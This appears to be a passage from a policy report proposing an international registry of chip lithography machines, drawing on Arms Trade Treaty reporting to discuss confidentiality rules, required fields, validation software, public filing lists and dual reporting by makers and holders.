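The agreement should specify who can read each field by default, so that governments don't have to decide with every report. The 17 states that have alternated between public and confidential arms reports seem to have decided each time. A sensible default would let member governments read every field except owner, site, exact installation date and last service, as in Arland's record. A government could ask for more secrecy or choose to publish more.

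A government that claims confidentiality should still have to fill in every required field. The Arms Trade Treaty lets governments withhold information from everyone, including the Secretariat, and a registry that copied this rule would let a country with twelve machines legally report only eleven. A confidentiality claim should limit who can read an entry, but the secretariat should always receive the full entry.

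#### Claims with reasons

Stohl and Bramlett ask governments to decide case by case which items are sensitive instead of restricting whole reports. They also suggest releasing part of the information about a sensitive item, such as the value of a shipment when its quantity is secret, or just the general type of weapon. Belgium's entry for missiles sent to Ukraine, which withholds only the number, shows that this can work.

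In a registry, a confidentiality claim should cover a field for all of a country's machines. If Arland restricted the operating status of only one of its 11 machines, intelligence services would want to know what was special about that machine. Restricting the field for all 11 reveals less and requires one decision from an official instead of 11. The drawback is that it also hides ten harmless entries, which Stohl and Bramlett want to avoid. Their approach seems better for arms reports, where the lines differ much more from one another.

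If a registry publishes only part of an entry, value is a poor substitute for quantity or model, because the price would reveal whether a machine was EUV or DUV. It would be safer to publish the year instead of the exact date, or the country instead of the site.

The treaty's form makes it optional to explain why data is withheld, but a registry should require governments to choose a reason from a short list and add a sentence of explanation that the secretariat can read. Transparency International's defence programme told the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting that reports to parliaments should have "narrowly defined security exceptions", and the same standard would suit a registry. Stohl and Bramlett also advise governments to check regularly whether their old reports should still be public or confidential. Few busy officials will do this unprompted, so each claim of confidentiality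 could lapse after two years unless the government renewed it.

#### Required fields and useful software

About half of the public arms reports for 2024 failed the ATT Monitor's tests of detail, partly because the treaty's form makes so much optional. All eight fields in Arland's record should be compulsory, with fixed definitions of terms like "site" and "owner". The owner field should also name the operator if that is a different company.

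Software can enforce some of this. At least half of the 20 governments that answered a survey for the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting said that validation checks, clear error messages and fields pre-filled from earlier reports would make them more likely to use the treaty's online tool. A registry's form could reject a blank site or a future date. It could also reject an unknown serial number, but the secretariat should log these attempts, because the machine may be a real one its maker failed to declare.

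Filling in fields from the last report saves time but makes it easy to confirm an old entry without checking it. The form should leave the site and operating status blank each time, since those entries are the most likely to be out of date.

#### A public list of who has filed

The secretariat should publish which governments and makers have filed, and when. Stohl and Bramlett want the Arms Trade Treaty's website to show when each report arrived and when it went online, and to mark updated reports clearly. These dates reveal nothing about the weapons. They would have prevented some of the confusion among analysts over on-time rates, and would let readers tell a confidential report from a missing one.

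A public list of which governments have filed their reports would help readers judge how far to trust the registry's totals. If Taiwan's last inventory is nine months old, for example, a world balance that shows no missing machines is weak evidence that none are missing. The list alone is unlikely to make governments file on time. Outsiders have been able to see for years which states had filed Arms Trade Treaty reports, and the on-time rate has never risen above 50%.

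#### Reports from both maker and holder

Comparing two reports is difficult under the Arms Trade Treaty because one is often missing, confidential, or too vague. A registry should require reports from both the maker and the government of the country that has the machine, and the maker should send its report directly to the secretariat. If the maker reported through its own government, that government could delay the report as a favour to the country that has the machine.

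*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar registry for AI chips, in which producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, and suggests that it could start with reports from just six companies. A lithography registry could start with even fewer makers, but it would need reports from resellers early on, because a used machine sold by a dealer may be the one that neither Veld nor Arland has declared.

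China's new manufacturers and their Chinese customers answer to the same government, so inspectors would have to visit the customers' fabs more often and also count the machines as they leave the manufacturers' factories.
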